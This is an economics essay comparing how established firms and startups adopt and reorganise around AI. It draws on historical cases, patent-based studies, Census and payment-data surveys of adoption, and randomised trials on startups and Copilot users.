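Commentators now apply the story to AI. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI's effect on jobs as still in an "ATM phase". Romero thinks companies that fit AI into existing workflows will struggle to cut many jobs, and that building a new structure around AI from scratch is the more interesting approach. Branwen similarly argues that existing companies have few gaps an AI could fill.

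Bank branches support only half of that argument. They suggest that a new way of serving customers can eliminate work that a retrofit leaves in place, but not that only a new company can introduce it. Bank of America, which is far older than the iPhone, offered its customers phone banking and closed branches. Chase, which put a kiosk of cash machines in the middle of a new branch in 2015, is still one of the country's largest banks. Apple came from outside banking, but it sold phones to the banks' customers and did not take over their deposits. An old insurer could likewise close its claims desks after its customers' personal AI agents began to file claims directly.

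### What made incumbents change

The three histories differ in how far incumbents reorganised and in what pushed them to do it.

| | Reorganisation by incumbents | Time taken | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Complete for local calls | 21 years from the first dial exchange to 60 percent of telephones, 59 to the last exchange | Rising cost and difficulty of manual switching as the network grew |
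| Mainframe users | Partial when the data end | 15 percent had removed their last mainframe after about five years | Easier and more flexible systems |
| Large banks | Substantial | 17 years for Bank of America to close 40 percent of its branches | Customers who could bank without a branch |

These cases all support claim (a), that incumbents reorganise slowly, though some of the delay was reasonable. The independent telephone companies lend a little support to claim (b). None of the cases supports claim (c), and competition from new firms doesn't appear to have been the main pressure in any of them. AT&T changed because its old method couldn't keep up with demand, and banks changed because their customers' behaviour did.

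An insurer may not face pressure like AT&T's for a long time. Its claims don't become harder to handle with each new customer, as telephone connections did, and it can hire more adjusters as business grows. Unless staff become scarce or the way customers make claims changes, the pressure to automate would have to come from the prospect of lower costs or from a competitor.

The choice of cases also favours incumbents. Customers had a strong reason to stay with AT&T because most other telephones were on its network. Banks have licences and deposits that a newcomer can't easily obtain. The mainframe study followed only organisations that were already large enough to own a mainframe.

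## Statistical studies of young and old firms when technology changes

Studying many technologies reduces the risk that a researcher has picked cases that favour one side. Crouzet and colleagues, whose model of accumulating rules appeared earlier, compiled a list of 10,876 twentieth-century inventions. They used language models to find the inventions in Wikipedia and then search the web for the company that was most successful in first bringing each one to market. They counted a company as young if it was less than ten years old at the time.

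Old firms led in most cases. Their share was roughly in line with their share of American employment, about 80 percent, so neither group did much better than its size would suggest. The list tracks commercialisation because companies sometimes fail to use what they invent, as Xerox did with the personal computer. However, it gives the car no more weight than a minor gadget, and an old firm can be new to an industry. Apple, for example, was 31 years old but new to telephones when it launched the iPhone. The paper includes Amazon among its examples of established companies because it pioneered cloud computing, but Amazon was eight when it launched its cloud service in 2002, so the list's definition would count it as young.

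Besides nylon, old firms led in antibiotics, television sets and jet engines. Pfizer and Merck already used large-scale fermentation, which helped them make antibiotics, and General Electric made generators and turbines before it made jet engines. New firms led in cars, aircraft, semiconductors and software, although General Electric repeatedly tried to enter software. Business schools often teach that old firms succeeded where the new technology suited their existing ways of working. This is plausible, but such an explanation is easy to find once the outcome is known. If General Electric had succeeded in software, somebody could have credited its long experience of engineering.

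### Predicting a change in working style

A fair test has to predict which technologies will be awkward for old firms before anyone knows how those firms did. Crouzet and colleagues make this prediction for each industry and year in five steps:

1. They take ratings of each occupation from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. It scores the importance of 16 characteristics, such as attention to detail, adaptability and leadership, from 1 to 5.
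2. They average these scores over the industry's workers to get its current working style.
3. They compare the text of the industry's new patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, treating routine and non-routine tasks separately.
4. They predict how many people each occupation will employ in the industry five years later. Employment tends to fall when patents resemble an occupation's routine tasks and to rise when they resemble its non-routine tasks.
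5. They work out the style of this predicted workforce and measure its distance from the current style.

The formula for the fourth step, where R and N measure how closely the patents match the occupation's routine and non-routine tasks, is:

log(future employment) = 0.293 − 0.056R + 0.029N + 0.955 × log(current employment)

Suppose an industry has 60 clerks, who score 4.5 for attention to detail and 3.5 for adaptability, and 40 programmers, who score 4.0 and 4.5. Its averages are 4.3 and 3.9. If the forecast based on patents is for equal numbers of clerks and programmers, the averages become 4.25 and 4.0. On these two characteristics, the distance is √(0.05² + 0.1²), or about 0.11. An equal shift toward clerks would give the same distance.

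As a side effect, the formula predicts that large occupations will shrink and small ones will grow, whatever the patents are about. With no relevant patents, an occupation of 10,000 people is predicted to fall to about 8,900 and one of 100 to grow to 109. Some of the predicted change in style is therefore unrelated to new technology.

### How young and old firms did

The predictions cover 2003 to 2019, so the tests say little about generative AI. They also exclude finance and insurance.

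In the first test, industries whose predicted change in style was one standard deviation larger attracted nearly 40 percent more venture capital (about 0.3 log points) the following year. The comparison adjusts for the year and for the market value of the industry's listed companies. Venture capitalists mostly back young firms, so they seem to have expected such firms to do well in these industries, though this test doesn't show whether they did.

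The second test compares listed American companies of different ages. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the predicted change in style, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| | Company aged 5 | Company aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of market value to book value | +0.21 | −0.13 |
| Sales growth over five years | +2.0 points | −2.6 points |
| Employment growth over five years | +2.1 points | −2.0 points |

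The effect turns negative between the ages of 13 and 20, depending on the outcome measured. It is fairly small. Even in an industry with an average change in style, a 5-year-old company's sales grow about 25 points more over five years than those of a 50-year-old company of the same size. The larger change in style adds about 5 points to that gap.

The growth tests have a quarter fewer observations than the valuation test, probably because many companies failed or were bought within the five years. If young companies failed more often, the figures overstate how well young companies did. The age effect doesn't seem to come from differences in size or money, since it remains after adjusting for either. Larger companies added more jobs than smaller ones of the same age when their industry's style changed. This is mildly encouraging for large incumbents, though they are usually old too.

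Census data on employment avoid the problem of missing failures because they give the total for all firms in an age group, so a closure lowers the total. In this third test, the same difference in predicted style was associated with 3.5 points more employment growth over five years among firms aged 1 to 5, and 4.3 points more among those aged 6 to 10. Among firms aged 11 to 15 and 16 to 20 it was only 1.1 points, although the shortfall for the 11-to-15 group could be due to chance. The census data don't give consistent ages for older firms, so this test compares young firms with slightly older ones and can't show how a century-old insurer would do.

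Having more patents in an industry didn't give young firms an advantage in either the listed-company or census tests. Industries with more patents didn't generally attract more venture capital either, though those with more breakthrough patents (ones unlike earlier patents but similar to many later ones) did. Crouzet and colleagues conclude that new technology threatens old firms when it requires a different style of organisation, but not necessarily otherwise.

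Patent counts may be too crude to support the first half of that conclusion. In a paper dated August 2026, the economist Mitsuru Igami and three co-authors compared American patents on liquid crystal displays with detailed records of new products and manufacturing processes. They found that the usual patent counts and citations failed to predict the real innovations. An industry could therefore have much new technology and few patents, or the reverse. Measures based on the text of patents did somewhat better, which offers some reassurance about the style measure because it also uses the text.

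Young firms may also grow faster because they choose different work. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) model firms that build up expertise in the technologies they have already developed. This gives old firms a good reason to stay with those technologies, while young firms, which have less expertise to give up, move into emerging ones. In such a market, young firms would lead in the new technology even if old firms had no committees to slow them down.

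### Why disk drive makers waited

Crouzet and colleagues argue that old firms aren't always held back by fear of competing with their own products. That fear seems to have mattered a great deal in the hard disk drive industry.

Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied how manufacturers of hard disk drives for desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. The industry is a popular example of established companies losing to newcomers. Over five generations of drives, only about half of the established companies adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

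Three forces could explain the timing. Cannibalisation, the replacement effect described earlier, would slow incumbents' adoption of the new technology, while pre-emption would speed it up. The third force is any difference between what incumbents and entrants pay to adopt it.

Comparing adoption dates can't separate these forces, so Igami built a model of the industry. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and therefore how much sales of new drives would reduce sales of old ones. From this Igami estimated production costs and the profit each firm would earn with any number of competitors. Igami then found the one-off adoption costs that best explained when firms adopted, entered and left. With the model complete, Igami could remove one force at a time and simulate the industry again.

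The results compare the shares of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drives by a given date, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap between entrants and incumbents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Same adoption cost for both | 51.7 |

Removing cannibalisation roughly halves the gap. The published version, Igami (2017), attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to cannibalisation. Pre-emption made incumbents move sooner, but not by enough to catch up, and it also limited the time they had to adopt. In the 2013 estimates, an incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year peaked at 37 percent around 1988 and then dropped to 1 percent, because about a dozen firms were already making the new drives.

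To remove cannibalisation, Igami simulated splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. In the simulation, about as many incumbents as entrants made the new drives during the 1990s. The split represents the separate unit discussed earlier under very favourable conditions, because the new firm could adopt the technology as cheaply as its parent, had no old profits to protect and never had to argue with the parent's managers.

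The last row of the table shows that adoption cost incumbents 1.99 in the model's units and entrants 4.60, which seems to count against the idea that old organisations are bad at change. Without this advantage, incumbents would have been much slower to adopt. But an entrant's cost includes getting into the industry, and it could recover 4.00 by selling up and leaving. Igami is inclined to treat the remaining 0.60 as the cost of the innovation itself. On that reading, entrants were better at innovating, and incumbents had lower adoption costs only because they were already in the industry.

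Incumbents that switched to the new drives survived well. At their peaks, seven incumbents and ten entrants were making these drives. Four of those incumbents and three of the entrants remained in 1998, while every firm that made only the old drives had gone. Entrants displaced the incumbents that never switched, as claim (c) predicts, but most of the survivors were incumbents.

Cannibalisation will probably matter less to an insurer than to these drive makers. An insurer that settles claims with an AI agent still sells the same policies, so the agent takes no sales from an older product. A law firm that bills by the hour is more like the drive makers, because it can't charge for the hours that AI saves. Another difference is that the drive makers agreed on a technological roadmap for future products. They had to decide when to adopt a known design, whereas firms redesigning their work around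 AI still have to find out which design works.

### Where productivity growth comes from

Disk drives were an unusually turbulent industry. In *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) estimated which firms produce productivity growth across the economy, using records of almost all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They attribute most of the growth to incumbents, defined as firms at least five years old.

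An earlier version of the paper (Garcia-Macia and colleagues 2016, revised 2018) gives the shares by decade. Incumbents produced 67.5 percent of the growth in 1983–1993, 77.0 percent in 1993–2003 and 79.2 percent in 2003–2013. Most of the incumbents' share came from improving products they already sold. Entrants that improved on another firm's product and took it over produced between 14 and 19 percent of the growth. This is the process closest to claim (c).

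The researchers inferred these innovations from changes in employment rather than observing them. In their model, a firm grows a little when it improves its own product and a lot when it captures a competitor's. Entrants employed a modest share of workers, so the model assigns them a modest share of the credit.

Judging innovation by employment would be unreliable for the firms that matter most here, new ones that replace human work with AI. Suppose a new insurer with 20 employees handled as many claims as an old one with 100. This method would treat the new insurer as a minor firm, even though its innovation was to handle those claims with so few people.

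Klenow and Li used the same census records for nearly the same years but got a much more favourable result for young firms. Firms aged 0 to 5 produced almost half of the growth, three times their share of employment. Large established firms employed a quarter of the workers but produced only a tenth of the growth. According to VoxEU's *Innovative growth accounting*, Klenow and Li infer new products from the opening and closing of plants, and improvements to old products from the rising market share of surviving plants. They agree that most growth comes from firms improving their own products, but these can include young firms.

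The contribution of new and young firms could be a fifth or a half, depending on the method and on which firms count as young. Either figure is an average over all industries and all kinds of innovation, including better shops and slightly cheaper production. A technology that requires firms to reorganise might favour entrants much more than average, as Igami's study of disk drives suggests, or it might hardly favour them at all.

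### What AI might score

Crouzet and colleagues score industries by year. They don't give a score for AI, but a researcher could adapt their method by using only AI patents. The score would probably be high in industries where AI changed the mix of occupations, for example by replacing clerks while firms hired more engineers. If the pattern from 2003 to 2019 held, the five-year gap in sales growth between a 5-year-old company and a 50-year-old one would be about 9 points wider in an industry that scored two standard deviations above average. That would help young companies, but it would be far from enough to push the old ones out of the market within a few years.

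AI could also transform an industry and leave its score at zero. Suppose an insurer has forty people at each of its five desks, and an AI agent lets it manage with four at each. It has cut nine-tenths of its jobs, but each occupation still makes up a fifth of the workforce, so the average working style doesn't change and the score would be zero. The agent has no occupation, so it doesn't enter the average.

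The prediction formula may also be wrong for AI. It predicts that employment in an occupation will rise when new technology resembles the occupation's non-routine tasks, because that was the pattern in the data used to fit it. An AI model that assesses photographs of a damaged car and writes to the customer does some of an insurance adjuster's non-routine work. Patents on such a model would raise the formula's prediction of adjuster employment, even though the insurer may want fewer adjusters.

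Patents are a particularly weak measure of innovation in office work. Garcia-Macia and colleagues point out that many innovative firms outside manufacturing don't patent at all. An insurer might close its approval desk and let an AI agent pay small claims without patenting anything.

The measure also misses changes within an occupation, because it gives each occupation the same style in every year. An adjuster who used to price repairs may now spend the day checking a sample of the agent's decisions and deciding which limits to change. That work calls for different habits and rules and could cause the kind of conflict the model describes, but the adjuster's job title and score would stay the same.

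## What surveys show about who uses AI and how deeply

Surveys avoid some problems of the studies in the last section because managers can report changes in the work that don't show up in patents or job titles. The surveys are also more recent. They measure fairly well how many firms use AI, but provide less information about what those firms do with it.

### The Census Bureau's count

The largest survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and divides them into six panels. It questions one panel every two weeks, so each business gets a questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year. About a tenth reply.

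Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI use "in any of its business functions". Some firms that used AI for hiring or accounting had answered no to the old question, according to a Bureau document quoted in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* by Ramp, a corporate card company that publishes a rival measure. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent, mostly because of the new wording, so figures from before and after aren't comparable.

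Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which tabulates the Bureau's figures. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has since started asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The rate for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

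In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated rates by firm size from the Census Bureau's file, averaging each rate over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms are clearly more likely than small ones to report using AI, but this is partly because they have more workers who might use it. Suppose every worker has a 1 percent chance of using AI in a way that their employer would report. A firm of 4 would then report AI use about 4 percent of the time, and a firm of 250 about 92 percent of the time. The rates in actual surveys are much closer together, perhaps because whoever fills in the form at a large firm never hears about minor uses.

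### Why other counts are higher

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey found that 69 percent of firms used AI, including 78 percent of those in the United States. The Census Bureau was reporting a US figure of 18 percent at the time.

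*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the difference to which firms the surveys reach and how they count them. The Census rate counts every firm equally, while the 78 percent figure is weighted by number of employees. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but provide 27 percent of the jobs. Those with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent of firms and provide 56 percent of the jobs. Applying the October rates in the table to these shares gives an estimate that about 23 percent of firms use AI and that those firms employ about 34 percent of workers.

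Weighting therefore explains only part of the gap. In the Census data for last winter, it raised the rate from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points short of 78. The economist John Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census study, explains most of the rest in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). When he and his colleagues adjusted the Census data to match the executive surveys more closely in firm size and industry, they got rates of 50 to 70 percent. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI, and that businesses answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial uses.

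Payment records provide a third measure of AI use. Ramp (2026) counts a business as a user if it paid for an AI product or service through Ramp in a given month. By this measure, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers used AI in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or understanding of a question, but they miss free tools, personal accounts and AI built into other software, so the true rate among Ramp's customers is probably higher. But those customers aren't typical of American firms, and Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that they were more likely than others to adopt AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses", which overlooks this difference.

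The Census rate is the best estimate of how many American firms use AI. Allen considers the 78 percent a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. Ramp's index is most useful for following spending month by month, which the surveys don't measure.

### Large firms and old firms

The claim that incumbents adapt slowly is about firms' age, but the Bureau publishes rates of AI use by size, industry and place, not by age. Size is a poor substitute for age because old firms tend to be larger. In this invented example, young firms are more likely to use AI at either size, yet a larger share of old firms use it overall.

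| | Young firms using AI | Old firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 of 20 (50%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Small | 150 of 600 (25%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 160 of 620 (26%) | 112 of 380 (29%) |

Real firms seem to follow a similar pattern. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger firms use AI more, while older firms and firms with older directors use it less. More productive firms also use it more, but they may have been more productive before they adopted it. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 OECD countries, finds that industry differences don't explain large firms' lead. In an earlier Census study, Bonney, Breaux and Buffington (2024) found that when they weighted firms by employment, the youngest and oldest firms used AI more than those in between. The oldest firms are often very large, which may explain their higher use.

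Large firms lead in AI adoption, and most firms with 250 or more employees are probably incumbents that were in business before generative AI arrived. This counts against the simplest version of claim (a), that established companies ignore AI while start-ups take it up. It is still consistent with a narrower version, that incumbents adopt AI but are slow to reorganise around it.

The effect of age appears much larger in bank records, mainly because there was little AI for older firms to buy in 2019. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* tracked small firms' payments for AI from 2019 to 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports that firms founded in 2025 took about six months to reach 10 percent adoption, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. Both groups therefore reached 10 percent in the same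 year, 2025.

A later JPMorganChase report on about 124,000 small businesses compares firms that kept paying for AI every month with firms that only tried it, and breaks down the results by age. In months 13 to 18, revenue was 6.1 percent ahead of the comparison group at firms up to three years old and 7.3 percent ahead at firms aged four to seven. Firms aged eight or more had no statistically significant gain at any point. Chi Mac, a co-author, told Lichtenberg that "legacy processes" were a hypothesis consistent with this result, but that it couldn't be tested with the data. Firms that were already growing may also have been more likely to keep paying, and young firms have more room to grow. Expenses rose nearly as much as revenue, so the younger firms grew, but this isn't evidence that they needed fewer people for the same work.

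### How far AI has changed the work

From November 2025 to early 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how they used AI. Bonney and colleagues report that 57 percent of firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers mainly used it to write, analyse documents and look things up. Of the firms using AI, 66 percent said it only assisted with existing tasks. Among firms where it had replaced some tasks, 71 percent said it had replaced only a small number.

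In *AI and Employment*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) reports that a smaller share of AI users in the same survey, 44 percent, said AI enhanced work an employee already did. The two figures are compatible if the 66 percent excludes firms that noticed no effect on tasks, which would be about a third of the firms using AI.

The most direct evidence on reorganisation is Tabarrok's report that 64 percent of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Only 15 percent had built new workflows, which is fewer than 3 in every 100 American firms. We would expect this if most firms were retrofitting. The 15 percent may also include many firms that made only small changes, such as writing a new procedure for drafting advertisements.

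The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI is also a poor measure of how deeply it uses AI. An insurer that gave every department an AI assistant might report ten functions, while one that replaced its five claims desks with an agent might report only one or two, although it had changed far more.

Spending varies much more than one would expect from the adoption rates. Kharazian reports that the median firm paying for AI through Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October, or less than a dollar per working day. The median among the top 1 percent was about $10,200 per employee. At that rate, a firm would spend more than $120,000 per employee a year, enough to hire another worker in many jobs. These top spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so many of them are probably young. But some of their spending may run AI products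 that they sell to customers rather than automate their own work.

Businesses also use AI mostly when their staff are at work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. That is probably right, but an agent that answered customers by itself would also process more tokens on weekdays if customers wrote mostly then.

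### Few reported effects on jobs

Last winter, 2.0 percent of firms using AI told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3 percent said it had increased it. Tabarrok notes that the figures were similar two years earlier, at 2.6 and 2.8 percent. But the newer survey question also counted firms that used AI only for tasks like accounting, and including them could hide larger cuts among heavy users. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment over three years, and 89 percent reported none on productivity. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

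Managers may also miss some of AI's effects. When a firm doesn't replace someone who leaves, nobody is dismissed, and its managers may not think of AI as the reason. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) finds slower hiring of this kind in Danish employment records. A later section covers this study.

Few firms cut jobs, but Bonney and colleagues find that cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations to use it. After accounting for both, they find no link between cuts and the number of tasks workers used AI for. Haltiwanger says that the firms reporting cuts were the ones making big organisational changes. This fits the view that AI replaces workers mainly where firms reorganise. It also suggests that some existing firms have begun to reorganise and replace workers with AI. This is only a correlation, though,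 and a firm already planning to shrink might reorganise and buy AI for that reason.

The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent on average. Executives at large firms expected bigger changes in both. These forecasts can't settle claim (c), because the executives were predicting what AI would do at their own firms and had no reason to count the jobs that would disappear if a start-up took their customers.

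### A stage or a limit

AI use may be at a similar stage to factories' use of electric motors in 1905. Most factories with motors would have looked like shallow users too if they had been surveyed then, and many of them later reorganised. Among firms where AI had taken over some tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October.

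Shallow use could also last if incumbents can't change their workflows, as Branwen argues, or if much of their work doesn't suit AI. In the 2024 Census study, the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business, though some may not have known what it could do. Agents have improved a great deal since last winter, so a firm that had good reason then to use AI only for drafting emails may have less reason now.

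To find out, researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years, but the Census Bureau replaces its sample every year. An insurer that bought AI assistants in 2025 and closed its claims desks in 2028 would probably not be surveyed in both years. Nine in ten firms already don't reply to the survey, and a firm driven out of business by a new competitor would also stop replying.

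## Randomised experiments on AI and the organisation of work

In surveys, the firms that reorganised around AI may have been ambitious ones that would have done well anyway. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the AI, the training or the new way of working to firms or workers. Researchers have run many such experiments on single tasks, but only a few provide much evidence on how a firm should arrange its work.

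### Showing startups what others had done

The best experimental evidence that reorganisation benefits firms comes from *Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026). They ran a trial with 515 startups in an online accelerator (a short training programme for young companies) that the business school INSEAD started in September 2025. The median startup had a team of four. Just over half of the startups had launched a product, and about a third had revenue.

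The trial concerns the "mapping problem", the search for where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. People tend to look for uses close to what they already do. A clerk in the claims office would soon discover that an AI assistant can draft letters, but might never ask whether the office needs an approval desk. Changes that create value only when made together are especially easy to miss.

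Every startup received credits and software worth about $25,000, and three hours of technical training a week. A lottery assigned 255 startups to a treated group and 260 to a control group. The groups differed mainly in what they were taught in a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group learned standard methods, such as describing an ideal customer and testing an idea before building it. The treated group studied diagrams of how other young companies had organised production around AI.

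*Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of these cases. FazeShift automates collecting payments from customers, which used to require clerks to copy figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. Its AI does the whole sequence and passes exceptions to people, much as in the redesigned claims office. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager could release features that used to require a team. Ryz Labs had several AI coding tools build the same product in parallel, then tested the best version with users. Ranger sold software testing as a manual service from the first day, automated the steps that turned out to be routine, and put off raising money.

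The treated startups did better on most measures by the end of the programme.

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control startups |
|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 11 points higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | About $220,000 less (39.5%) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

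Almost all the extra tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. The treated startups did no more selling or pitching to investors than the others. Both groups used AI about equally for research and writing, and the treated group's extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy.

### How much weight the revenue figure can bear

Founders reported their own revenue in weekly progress reports and knew which workshops they had attended. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) listed revenue as a secondary outcome in the plan they registered in September 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. The more secondary outcomes a trial has, the more likely one of them is to show a large difference by chance.

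The results cover only ten weeks, and the March 2026 paper came out before the six-month check was due. The treated startups may have built better businesses or just started earning a few months sooner. The registration listed 585 enrolled startups, 70 more than the final sample. Reported attrition was only 1.6 percent and similar in both groups, but if many of those 70 left after the lottery, the comparison would be less reliable.

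The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average gain is a poor guide to the typical startup. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other 10 earn $20,000 each, for a total of $290,000. If those 10 earned $46,000 each instead, the total would be $550,000, or 1.9 times as much, with no change for the other 90. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one treated startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. Kim and colleagues planned to cap financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, which limits the influence of one or two very successful startups but doesn't make the average representative.

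*The Mapping Problem*, a page-by-page blog post on the paper, points to a chart in which 46.6 percent of treated startups and 48.1 percent of control startups had revenue. If the chart describes the end of the programme, the workshops didn't increase the share of startups with revenue, and the whole gain came from higher revenue among those that had any. That would fit the large gains at the top but is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers.

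The abstract gives no confidence interval for the 1.9, and the interval is probably wide because revenue varies so much between startups. For outside capital, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes p < 0.05, which means a 95 percent interval excludes zero. If p was only just below 0.05, the interval would run from just above zero to about $440,000.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by about 26 percent. This is the same result in another form, since 2.7 additional uses would multiply revenue by 1.26^2.7, or about 1.9. The 26 percent estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more AI uses. But founders also learned from Ranger's example to sell from the first day, which could bring in money sooner with or without AI.

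The same example may explain part of the fall in outside capital. The trial measured how much founders expected to raise, and the treated founders had just studied a company that delayed raising money. The measure of labour demand was also a forecast, based on the kinds of skills founders wanted to hire. The treated startups grew faster without planning to hire more, but the trial doesn't show that AI replaced anyone they already employed.

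There is strong evidence that the workshops led founders to use AI more widely, and fairly good evidence that they helped startups win customers within ten weeks. The revenue figure is too uncertain to be used to estimate the value of reorganisation, and it compares two sets of workshops rather than firms that did and didn't reorganise.

### What the founders had not found by themselves

The control startups had the same tools and technical training as the treated ones, and few old habits to overcome. They still found fewer uses for AI and won fewer customers, so being new isn't enough, which complicates claim (b), that entrants reach the better design first. FazeShift and Gamma had found designs worth copying, but most founders in the trial apparently needed somebody to show them such designs.

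This result also offers incumbents some encouragement, because an hour a week of case studies was enough to change what founders did, and an old insurer's managers could study the same cases. If they keep the five desks mainly because they have never seen an office without them, consultants, trade journals and new recruits could fix that fairly quickly. If the obstacles are accumulated rules and shared codes, the managers might learn new ideas from the workshop and still be unable to make changes that a team of four could make over a weekend.

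Clark takes the trial as a sign that firms with AI at their core will out-compete those without it, and expects a new class of firms to displace less efficient ones. This is claim (c), which the trial can't support because it included no established firms and every startup in it had AI. *The Mapping Problem* makes a similar objection and notes that Kim and colleagues themselves doubt whether the results apply to established firms. It adds that they counted tasks but didn't measure the quality of the work. One startup used AI to draft plans for clinical trials, where a serious mistake might take much longer than ten weeks to notice.

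An earlier trial suggests that access to AI doesn't help much if people don't know what to do with it. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs business advice from GPT-4 over WhatsApp in a trial with 640 participants. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the assistant had no overall effect, but revenue rose 15 percent among high performers and fell 8 percent among low performers. Kim and colleagues found no such split between startups that began ahead and those that began behind, perhaps because the workshops gave everyone worked examples to follow. This explanation is only a guess, because the two trials used different models and studied very different businesses.

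### What one worker can change alone

The largest experiment inside existing firms tested the effect of adding AI to software that workers already used. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. A lottery decided who got Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing software. The study used records from that software to measure how workers spent their time.

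This table shows the effect of getting access to the AI, whether or not a worker used it. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −1.66 to −0.92 |
| Blocks of time free of email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +1.03 to +1.85 |
| Meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.17 |
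| Writing in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | −0.08 to +0.30 |

Workers with Copilot spent over an hour less on email each week than workers without it, while replying to about as many conversations. Their time in meetings hardly changed, and the confidence interval rules out an average saving of one minute or more a week.

The researchers estimate that regular users saved much more time on email, about 3.6 hours a week. This estimate attributes the whole saving to the roughly one in three workers who became regular users because they were given access. If occasional users also saved time, the estimate is too high. The paper's current abstract instead gives a saving of two hours for the 80 percent of treated workers who used Copilot, measured over the second half of the experiment.

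Dillon and colleagues think the difference between email and meetings comes from coordination. Workers can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anybody, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. In the claims office, an adjuster could start dictating letters to an AI assistant, but couldn't decide alone that claims no longer need the supervisor's signature.

Another explanation is that people hold more meetings when meetings get better. If AI takes the notes, a team might save ten minutes on one meeting and spend them on another. The companion paper *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers 56 of the firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. Some of those results will be due to chance, but the average may be close to zero partly because real increases at some firms offset real decreases at others.

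The results for documents fit the coordination explanation less well. Copilot's clearest effect on writing was on documents that several people worked on. Regular users finished these about three days sooner, down from an average of twelve days. Documents written by one person took as long as before. AI can evidently save time on shared work, perhaps because each person can use it to catch up on colleagues' edits without changing who does what. Workers also didn't take responsibility for noticeably more documents.

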